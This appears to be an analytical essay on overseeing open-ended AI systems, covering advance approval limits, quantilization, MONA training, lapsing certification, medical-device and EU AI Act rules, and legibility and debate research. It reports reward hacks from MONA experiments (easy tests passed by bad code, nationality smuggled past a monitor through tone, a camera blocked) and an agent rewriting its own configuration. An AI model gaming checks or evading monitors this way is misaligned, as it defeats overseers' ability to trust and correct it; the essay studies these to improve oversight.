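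Testing before sign-off suits a robot whose design then stays the same, but an archive keeps changing. Suppose the engineer tests 3,000 programs and finds none that do harm. If later programs were independent draws from the same source, she could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would be harmful. But then her expected loss in predicting each later program would be the same, as it is for television noise, and the archive wouldn't be novel. So this guarantee can't hold for the features that make an archive open-ended. She can still rely on it for harm if she has a separate reason to think the rate of harm stays the same while the programs change.

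### How many programs can she approve at once?

The course of lessons makes the step limit easy to calculate. Each program adds one new lesson, and her loss on a program is the total difficulty of the lessons in it that she hasn't learned. Suppose she can responsibly approve a program in advance if her loss on it is at most 25. The 25 represents how much ignorance her other precautions, such as backups and an isolated machine, can make up for.

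If every lesson has a difficulty of 1, her loss on the program n places ahead is n, so she can approve the next 25 programs. Once she has read those, she can approve another 25, and she can continue like this forever.

If lesson k has a difficulty of 2k − 1, her loss after t programs on the one n places ahead is (t + n)² − t², and her permission soon runs out:

| Programs read | Loss on the next program | Loss on the one after that | Programs she can approve |
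|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 11 | 24 | 2 |
| 10 | 21 | 44 | 1 |
| 12 | 25 | 52 | 1 |
| 13 | 27 | 56 | 0 |

After 13 programs, she can't approve even one more in advance, although she has read everything and the archive is still learnable. She has to either check each program after it appears or accept a higher limit. To keep approving programs in advance, one at a time, she would need a limit of 201 by the time she had read 100 programs.

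In the course with shrinking difficulties, by contrast, her loss stays below 0.1 on every program after the tenth, so she could approve the whole endless archive at once. Whether she can approve an open-ended system's outputs in advance therefore depends on how fast the difficulty grows, which the definition does not specify.

The limit of 25 applies to the hardest program in a batch. If the harms could add up, she might want to apply it to her total loss over the batch instead. In the steady course the losses are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which add up to 21 for six programs and 28 for seven, so she could approve only six.

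Sheth and colleagues propose "complexity budgets", which would limit how much or how quickly artifacts change from one to the next. In the example, a cap of 1 on the difficulty of each lesson turns the growing course into the steady one, so the engineer can again approve 25 programs at a time. The archive is still open-ended, because her loss rises without end whenever she stops reading. This seems to me the most promising of their proposals, because it limits only the part of novelty that prevents approval in advance.

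Complexity is hard to measure. Lines of code are easy to count, but a short program can be harder to follow than a long one. The engineer could measure her own surprise instead. A model given the same archive would be used to predict each program, and the system would release the predictable ones and hold the others for her. She would be approving this process, and she would still need separate tests for programs that are predictable but harmful.

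### Is there a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty?

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended AI faces a trilemma between safety, speed and novelty, in which "improving performance along any two dimensions necessarily degrades the third". Speed here is the rate at which the system produces artifacts. They call the trade-off structural, but they don't derive it from novelty and learnability or any other premises.

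They offer the agent software OpenClaw as an illustration. Within 60 days of its launch, it reportedly had more than 300,000 users, and its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This is a fair warning about fast growth, but without a slower-growing registry for comparison, it can't show that speed caused the vulnerabilities. The number of users or skills also doesn't measure novelty.

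Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A badly designed system can often improve in all three respects at once. For example, adding a proof checker may let a system release unfamiliar theorems faster and with fewer errors than it could with human referees. The weaker claim in the caption of the paper's diagram, that nobody can maximize all three at once, is easier to believe.

Given some assumptions, the step limit produces a trade-off between speed and novelty. Suppose the engineer catches up with the archive once a day, and the system then makes s programs, each adding a lesson of difficulty d. Her loss on the day's last program is s × d, which must not exceed 25. The system can make 25 programs a day at difficulty 1, or five a day at difficulty 5. At that limit, raising either number without lowering the other means she approves programs she doesn't understand well enough.

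But this trade-off assumes that her limit is fixed and that safety depends on her foresight. Better tools or a second engineer might raise the limit, and her foresight may matter much less if the system runs on a well-isolated machine. So the trilemma looks like a real constraint on a particular overseer at a particular time, but the case that it is inescapable hasn't been made.

Ecoffet and colleagues discussed the same tension more tentatively in 2020. They imagined one society whose scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and another in which a central agency controls what scientists study and tell one another. They expected the first to spread some discoveries better kept private and the second to progress slowly, and they left open how to design a system better than either. Sheth and colleagues recommend that designers state the balance they have chosen and vary it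 with the stakes, allowing more exploration in art and games than in drug discovery, which is good advice even if the trade-off turns out to be avoidable.

### Staying near known examples

Another of their proposals, constrained exploration, would keep a system within a small distance, ε, of behaviors that people already know to be safe. The engineer could approve in advance any program within ε of one she trusts.

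How far the system can move depends on whether the set of trusted programs grows. If the set stays fixed, the system can never go far from it, although it may still find surprises nearby. If every accepted program joins the set, the system can move away in small steps, and after 100 of them it may be 100 times ε from where it began. Checking each program before it joins would help only against harms that the check can detect.

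Distance may also be the wrong thing to limit. AI developers commonly penalize a model during training for moving too far from its initial behavior. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that this distance is not directly connected to how dangerous, surprising or hard to supervise an action is. Sheth and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They want novelty measures that also account for how close an artifact comes to breaking a safety constraint, and suggest that language models might estimate this when nobody can write the constraint down formally.

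The remaining problem is learning where the dangerous region is without entering it, which Ecoffet and colleagues call "selective discovery". They suggested a simple benchmark in which a search must find as many new robot behaviors as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. An ordinary search would learn about walls by hitting them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not where a single crash would be a disaster. They wanted to know when such avoidance is possible, and what it takes to achieve it with a given level of confidence.

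A method called quantilization puts a numerical limit on risk. Instead of choosing the best option it can find, the system picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the options that a trusted source would produce. Any particular outcome is then at most ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source. So if trusted programmers write a dangerous program once in 100,000 attempts, the system will do so at most once in 10,000. The engineer could approve that risk without predicting any of the programs.

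Farquhar and colleagues point out that the right fraction and the right trusted source are hard to choose. An open-ended archive adds a further problem because it builds on its own output. If each generation becomes the trusted source for the next, the factor of ten applies each time, and after five generations the guarantee limits the chance of a dangerous program only to 100 percent. Using the human programmers as the trusted source each time would preserve the guarantee, but the system would then hardly ever write a program that those programmers would almost never write.

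### Approving one step at a time

MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") limits how far ahead training teaches an AI agent to plan. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its total reward over all its steps. The agent may then learn a *reward hack*, a strategy that scores well but that its developers would reject if they understood it. A hack spread over several steps is especially hard to notice because each step may look harmless.

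With MONA, training takes account of only one step at a time:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, which she must make without seeing what the step leads to. Training doesn't reward the agent for taking a step whose later benefits she can't foresee. The agent can still learn long plans, but they depend on her foresight.

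Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training in three experiments, giving both methods the same rewards. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how thoroughly they covered the task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests and then bad code that passed them. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code, judged by a separate set of good tests.

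In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored better than it could have without knowing the nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that knowledge, and its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

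In the third experiment, an agent moved around a grid and earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could push in both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one, as intended. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same researchers, adds that MONA training stopped even an agent that was already cheating when the training began.

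These results are good evidence that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but much weaker evidence about a system that runs for months. The researchers designed all three settings to encourage cheating. The two with language models lasted only two steps each and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

MONA also reduces performance, which Farquhar and colleagues illustrate with AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because a human overseer wouldn't have seen its value in time to approve it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first.

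Despite this drawback, a MONA agent need not be limited to imitating people. If the approval reflects how well a given expert would do from each position, a perfectly trained MONA agent provably earns at least as much reward as that expert, because at every step it chooses the action that would leave the expert in the best position to continue.

The overseer also needs only to see the point of a step when the agent proposes it, not to predict it herself. Evaluating a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so an unfamiliar sorting method could win her approval. A step whose use becomes clear only much later probably wouldn't, and open-ended search is supposed to preserve such steps, like the precursor to wings that doesn't yet make an animal faster. She could approve odd steps because they look interesting. The agent would still have no incentive to prepare a hack several steps ahead,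 but she wouldn't know where the steps she approved led.

Handing the approval to a better forecaster can bring the hack back. This happened in a variant of the loan experiment, where the researchers let a frozen model finish the task and based the approval on its decision. The agent learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries. A prediction market could fail in a similar way. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high score and bid accordingly, and the overseer would approve the summary without learning why they expected it to score well. According to *MONA three month later*, the purpose of the method is to restrict feedback from the future to paths that "a trusted human can imagine" and approve of.

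The size of a step also matters. MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as code that lists the expected answers to the tests. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want each step to be smaller than any single step that could do unacceptable harm. They admit that this could be a severe constraint for a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. The engineer has the same problem after 13 programs of the growing course, when one whole program is already too much to approve. She might approve each program in parts, provided the danger isn't in how the parts combine.

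### Certificates that lapse

An overseer approves a system based on what she knows at the time, but the system may change afterwards. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the resulting change in its behavior only two weeks later. By then, any approval of the original configuration would have been out of date.

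They try to express this problem in a formula. R_t(A_T) is the harm that an overseer expects from artifact T, given what she has seen by time t, and ε is the highest risk she accepts. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* for which

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

Both risks are estimates from the same moment, t. Suppose the engineer has read ten programs and accepts a 1 percent risk of serious harm. She puts the risk at 0.5 percent for program 11 and 3 percent for program 110. Under the formula, this is a failure, even though no certificate has lapsed and she can approve program 11 and refuse program 110.

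Now suppose she puts the risk of program 30 at 0.5 percent and approves it in advance. After ten more programs, she raises her estimate to 3 percent. Her approval has lapsed, but the formula can't register this because it contains no later estimate. To capture a lapse, it would have to compare estimates of the same artifact from two times, t < s < T:

R_t(A_T) ≤ ε and R_s(A_T) > ε

The paper also rightly warns that early artifacts may not represent the risks of later ones, and the original formula does capture this. But the paper presents safety as something that changes over time, and expressing that change requires the second estimate. The paper's formula for the failure of alignment certification has the same flaw.

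The corrected version also limits how often approvals should lapse if the engineer's probabilities are consistent. Her later estimate of a program's risk will then, on average, equal her present one. A program she now puts at 0.5 percent has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching 5 percent by any given later reading, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.5 percent. If she approves 1,000 such programs in advance, as many as 100 might be expected to reach 5 percent without any mistake on her part, so she needs a way to withdraw permission before those programs run. She may misjudge the probabilities for unfamiliar programs, and then even more approvals could lapse.

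### Rules for products that change after approval

Regulators have begun to approve some changes to AI products in advance. In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan describes the changes the maker plans and how it will assess them. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can update the device without a new application for each covered change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

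The FDA issued a draft of this guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 18, 2025. Its recommendations don't create legally enforceable duties.

The European Union's AI Act follows a similar idea. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". The full wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, says that for systems that continue to learn after release, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's introductory text, adds that the change must also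 have been assessed at that time.

Companies don't have to comply with these high-risk rules yet. The EU adopted an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, on July 8, 2026, and published it on July 24. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written shortly before the adoption, reports that lawmakers had agreed to move compliance to late 2027 or 2028. So it is too early to know how strictly regulators will read the exception.

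CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives a hypothetical example of an approved change that still causes trouble. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates patients' risk before surgery, and others use that estimate to suggest anesthetic doses and trigger alarms on the ward. The first vendor retrains its system on more recent patients, as its approved plan permits, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly people. But its scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. An archive whose programs build on one another could have this problem at every step.

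It is unclear whether either set of rules could cover such an archive, because the engineer can't list the programs it will produce. She could write a plan that says, "The system will add any program that passes these tests", but that specifies the procedure, not the changes. A regulator might reasonably decide that she has predetermined nothing important. CERRE also observes that providers can strategically define the first assessment broadly, which can spare them later reassessments. That gives a regulator another reason to be wary of vague plans.

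### A true result withheld from publication

An overseer may also have to decide who should see a result, even when it is correct. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. The weaknesses are mathematical and had always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods.

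In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other cryptographic attacks found with an AI model, noting that neither affected any system in use. Publication in the two cases seems to have depended less on the mathematics than on who relied on the cryptography and how quickly they could replace it, which a proof checker can't determine. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the December findings posed no immediate threat to the public, but they decided to move their own systems to newer standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027.

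The companies prepared for these weaknesses without having to foresee them. They test their models' cryptographic abilities before release so that defenders have time to act on the findings. The engineer could likewise decide, before her system starts, that any program capable of breaking a cipher goes first to a small group and stays off the network. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested learning from fields that already make such decisions, including computer security, where researchers try to disclose software flaws responsibly, and biodefense, where they have to weigh secrecy against informing the public. The engineer's rule would work only if someone recognized that a program could break a cipher, and an odd data structure that happened to weaken one might not look like cryptography.

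Because the companies withheld their methods, most readers can't check the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat. Anyone looking for such weaknesses also now knows from the announcement that some exist.

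## Keeping the overseer able to understand new outputs

The engineer could judge more programs, both before and after they arrive, if she understood more of her archive. Learnability is the half of the definition that helps her, because it requires that reading earlier programs help her predict later ones. Hughes and colleagues rely on it when they argue that any open-ended system worth building should help its human observers keep understanding what it produces. They want people to understand enough to see why a new artifact matters and give informed guidance, even if that understanding is incomplete. They also want the system to alert people to outputs that are unexpected and possibly important.

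Designers need to keep the overseer able to understand new outputs, but nobody may be able to do this fully. Some of the best evidence on whether people can learn from a system that outperforms them comes from Go and chess, where programs overtook people years ago.

### What Go professionals learned

Hughes and colleagues write that people can improve their win rate against AlphaGo by learning from how it plays, but the study they cite measured something else. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made in games against one another between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to score the first 60 moves of each game:

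quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's best move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo estimates a player's chance of winning at 55 percent after KataGo's preferred move and 52 percent after the player's actual move, the player's move scores 97.

The quality of human Go play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and superhuman programs came out in 2017. Shin and colleagues also found the first move in each game that led to a sequence nobody had played before. These new moves used to score about 0.61 points worse than other moves. After the programs appeared, the new moves improved by about 1.11 points and the other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

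Several checks suggest that the players did more than memorize the programs' moves. About 60 percent of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and 99 percent of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorized sequence would no longer help.

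The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but the sudden change after 66 flat years makes the programs a very plausible cause. A bigger concern is that KataGo, which has a blind spot for large rings of stones, did the scoring. If professionals had picked up similar blind spots from the programs they studied, KataGo's scores would probably not show it. The study also doesn't show that people could keep up with the programs. Professionals got better, but the programs remained far stronger, and nobody tested whether the players could predict what the next version would do.

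### Teaching grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people ideas taken directly from AlphaZero's network, which turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. For many positions, the researchers compared the numbers along AlphaZero's preferred line of play with those along worse lines it had considered. They looked for simple patterns that were stronger in the preferred line, and called each one a concept.

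Most of the concepts were of no use for teaching. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know a concept, trained it on example positions, and tested it on new ones. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They then removed 27.1 percent of the remainder because human games could account for those concepts about as well as AlphaZero's games, which left fewer than two in 100 of the original candidates.

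Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the last stage. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, but by very different amounts. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, and another from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15.

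Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. Four people is a tiny sample, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared its progress with that of a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison for the grandmasters would have shown how much of their improvement came from the concepts.

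In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The researchers could explain this line, but they say it isn't clear what idea it shares with the other examples of the same concept. The grandmasters also never got a name or description for any concept. So a person might learn to use an idea without being able to state it, and an engineer in that position couldn't write it into a specification or explain it to a colleague.

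Looking for familiar concepts inside a system may also work worst where the system is most unusual. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers that drive its stronger play.

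Chess is also an easy case because its rules never change. Hughes and colleagues point out that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, would take formidable effort for every new domain. They hope AI can automate this work, but the explanations would have to become more complex as the artifacts do. They call a system that could do this a "universal explainer", a term from David Deutsch. Building one might be about as hard as building the open-ended system.

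### Authors who can't explain their own results

Researchers can now use AI to produce correct results without understanding them. The organizers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 for this reason. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem or why anyone studies it. The committee worries that such authors would give talks and be unable to answer basic questions.

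The policy document also raises concerns about the number of submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. In November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665. The document also reports that submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

Each STOC submission now needs a 20 to 30 minute video showing at least one author explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides and organize the talk, but a human author has to present it, and the explanation should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. STOC's call for papers adds that the committee may reject a paper without full review if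 its main ideas are too hard to find.

These rules are good evidence that experts in one field see people producing correct work they don't understand. The counts are weaker evidence, because they don't show how many of the 1,665 papers came from authors who couldn't explain them. The video also seems a fairly weak test. The committee is worried about authors who can't answer questions, but an author doesn't have to answer any in a recording and could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. A ten-minute live conversation would be harder to fake, but 1,665 of them would take almost 280 hours, plus scheduling.

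The engineer could adopt a similar rule for her archive. Somebody would have to explain each new program and answer a colleague's questions about it before other programs could build on it. She would then at least find out when nobody can explain a program.

### Training models to write readable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with grade-school math problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, estimates whether each is right. The prover must sometimes write a convincing correct solution and sometimes a convincing wrong one. The verifier learns to tell them apart, which pushes the prover toward correct solutions that a weaker reader can check.

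The prover, which was trained to be readable as well as correct, got 60 percent of the problems right, while a model trained only to be correct got 80 percent. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided nearly all of the loss in accuracy by training a solver only to get the right answer and a separate translator to rewrite its solution in a form that the verifier can check. The solver got 57.0 percent of the problems right alone and 56.9 percent with the translator. A single model trained by a method like Kirchner's got only 22.3 percent, although Kim and Lee suspect that having no room to reason before writing its solution also lowered its score.

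The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their method also needs an answer key. During training, the translator earns a reward for a convincing solution if the solver's answer is correct and a penalty if it is wrong. The engineer has no such key for a program nobody has seen before. A translator trained on problems with known answers might still work on her archive, but she would have to test it there.

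A translation may also give different reasons from the ones the solver used. This doesn't matter if the overseer only wants to check a finished answer, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on its source. But she learns less from it about how the system works, and so about what it will do next.

Other researchers train models to write reasoning that is easier to follow. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) takes this approach, using several different models as listeners. It reports that a version trained only for faithfulness, meaning that the model uses the reasoning it writes down, gained an average of 1.5 points on a readability scale from 0 to 4. An AI model gave the scores, so people may not have noticed the same improvement.

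Without such training, stronger models may become harder for weaker readers to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models. They gave two much weaker models progressively longer opening parts of each piece and recorded how often the weaker models could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked second to last for helpfulness, but one of the next most accurate ranked first, so a capable model can write reasoning that weaker readers can use.

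Both readers were small models, and a person might get stuck in different places. Roytburg and colleagues also had to leave out the leading companies' models, because those companies show users only a summary of the reasoning. An overseer who buys access to such a model would also see only the summary.

### Explanations that people like and explanations that help

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 participants recruited in university classes to judge solutions that GPT-5 had written in six formats. The researchers had put a single error into some of the solutions. Participants had to say whether a solution contained an error and, if so, at which step.

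| Format | Chose it as favorite | Saw an error in a correct solution | Found the step with the error | Would rely on it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |

The most popular format was a plan followed by its execution, but people found the error far more often in plain step-by-step reasoning. The gap in false alarms is less certain. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, and about half of the solutions were correct, so 19.2 and 7.7 percent probably represent about five people and two people. The gap in finding errors is much larger and harder to explain by chance. The problems were easy for GPT-5, and a format that works for four steps of arithmetic might not work for a long program. Still,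 the engineer shouldn't choose a format by asking her colleagues which one they like.

AIs can also help a human judge by debating each other. One might claim that a program is safe while another claims that it has a security hole, each citing evidence and attacking the other's case. If the dispute comes down to whether line 40 checks a password, the judge can read that line without understanding the other 10,000. Hughes and colleagues mention debate as a design that might make human control easier. They also cite early evidence that language models reason better after debating one another, but this evidence doesn't show that a human judge will pick the right side.

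Debate works only if one of the AIs finds the flaw and can reduce it to a point the judge can settle. If both AIs miss the security hole, the engineer never hears about it. If the danger depends on a new idea that takes a month to learn, she may have to go by which AI sounds more convincing.

Conferences have begun to try using AI to help check papers. Before the submission deadline for STOC 2026, the conference offered authors an optional review from a tool designed to check mathematical rigor. Only the authors and the experiment's organizers saw the reviews, so authors could fix mistakes without the tool influencing the committee. For 2027, reviewers may use language models, but the committee expects them to make their own judgments. It will be hard to know whether they do, because a reviewer who agrees with a model may have checked its argument or just accepted it.

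### An AI overseer that learns along with the system

The engineer may eventually be unable to follow the archive, even with help. Hughes and colleagues note that an AI with a much larger memory might still be able to follow it. As an overseer, that AI could read every program, warn her about the dangerous ones, and keep improving its predictions.

The chess study gives a small piece of evidence on how well an AI learner can stand in for a human one. After 50 passes through a small set of examples of a concept, the earlier version of AlphaZero reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. It had learned all 13 concepts that the grandmasters studied, but the grandmasters improved on only eight, did no better on three and did worse on two. Some of this is noise because there were so few puzzles per concept, but an AI's ability to learn something doesn't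 guarantee that people can learn it too.

If the engineer relies on an AI overseer, she no longer needs to understand each program, but she needs a good reason to trust the overseer. She could plant flaws in some programs and count how many the overseer finds. If she planted 300 and it found them all, she could be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 flaws of that kind. But she can only plant flaws that she understands, so she can't use this method to test the overseer on the flaws she doesn't understand, which are the ones she most needs it to find.

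She might instead build a chain in which she checks an AI slightly more capable than she is, that AI checks a more capable one, and so on up to an AI that can follow the archive. Each step would be small enough to check, but mistakes add up. If each of five links passes on a genuine warning 95 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, only about 77 percent of genuine warnings reach her.

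Several overseers checking the same programs would do better. If two of them each miss 10 percent of the dangerous programs, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent get past both. But their mistakes may well be related if companies trained them on similar data, and especially if they are copies of the model that writes the programs. So she should use models from different developers and measure how often they miss the same planted flaws.

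She also has to decide whether to feed the overseer's verdicts back into the system. If she does, the overseer becomes a proxy observer, and the system may learn to write programs that the overseer passes, whether or not they are safe. She could use one overseer to guide the system and keep another whose verdicts the system never receives. If the two begin to disagree more often, the system may have learned to exploit the first.

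### Learning to expect bad programs

Teaching the engineer to predict programs, even perfectly, wouldn't teach her to tell good ones from bad ones. Suppose that more and more programs in the archive send records of their users' activity to an outside server. The first one alarms her. By the fiftieth, she expects it, and her prediction loss has fallen as learnability requires, but she may also have stopped thinking of it as a fault.

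The chess study counted a grandmaster's answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where AlphaZero's wins show that it plays well. In an archive with no such test of quality, the same experiment would record a success even if the system had taught the engineer to choose bad programs.

People don't reliably put more trust in the formats that help them find mistakes, either. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, participants said they would rely more on solutions that gave a plan and then carried it out than on solutions divided into smaller problems. But they found the error in only 57 percent of the faulty solutions with a plan, compared with 90 percent of those divided into smaller problems. A system that learned to write whatever people trusted might therefore make their judgment worse.

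I think this objection is correct, so learnability can't be enough for oversight. Understanding still helps, because someone who knows how a program works is more likely to notice a hidden transfer of data, provided she still cares about it. The engineer can guard against getting used to bad programs by measuring her prediction and her judgment separately. Every few months, she could take a test with planted flaws, scored against standards she wrote down before the archive started. If her predictions improve while she finds fewer flaws, she is probably learning to accept what she should reject. She could also show a sample of programs to a colleague who has never read the archive. The colleague will predict them badly, but may be shocked by something the engineer no longer notices.

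### The cost of waiting for people

Suppose the system writes 100 programs a day and the engineer has time to understand only five. If she releases only the ones she understands, the backlog grows by 95 a day, to almost 35,000 in a year. She could slow the system to five a day, but then she would give up 95 percent of its output. Some of the lost programs might have repaired security holes or helped to design a medicine. A less careful competitor might also release similar programs first, and then her caution would put her at a large disadvantage without making the world much safer.

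Those figures assume that she has to understand every program equally well. In practice, she can use a sorting program safely if she understands the statement that Lean has proved about it, even if she doesn't understand how the program works. A new idea that a thousand later programs will use may deserve a month of her time. Kim and Lee's result also suggests that a system can use its full ability to solve a problem while another model writes the readable version, so readability need not always make the system less capable, although someone still has to read that version.

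More engineers could share the reading, each following a different part of the archive, much as scientists specialize. This works less well for dangers that arise when programs from different parts interact, because each engineer may understand only some of the programs involved, so someone would also need to study the interactions.

Limiting output is a less precise approach. STOC's cap of five papers per author may keep the committee's workload manageable, but it doesn't help anyone understand a paper faster, and the total number of papers still roughly doubled. Capping the archive at five programs a day would have the same weakness if the programs kept getting harder to understand. The engineer would do better to set the pace by how well she and her colleagues do on tests of understanding, and to let the system run faster when they are keeping up.

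How long the overseer should be willing to wait depends mainly on what harm a program could do if she released it too soon. Waiting a month for somebody to understand a file compressor that runs on an isolated machine would probably be a waste, but a month's delay is reasonable for a program that controls a hospital's drug pumps. The hardest case is an urgent repair to those pumps that nobody yet understands, because patients could be harmed whether she releases it or waits.
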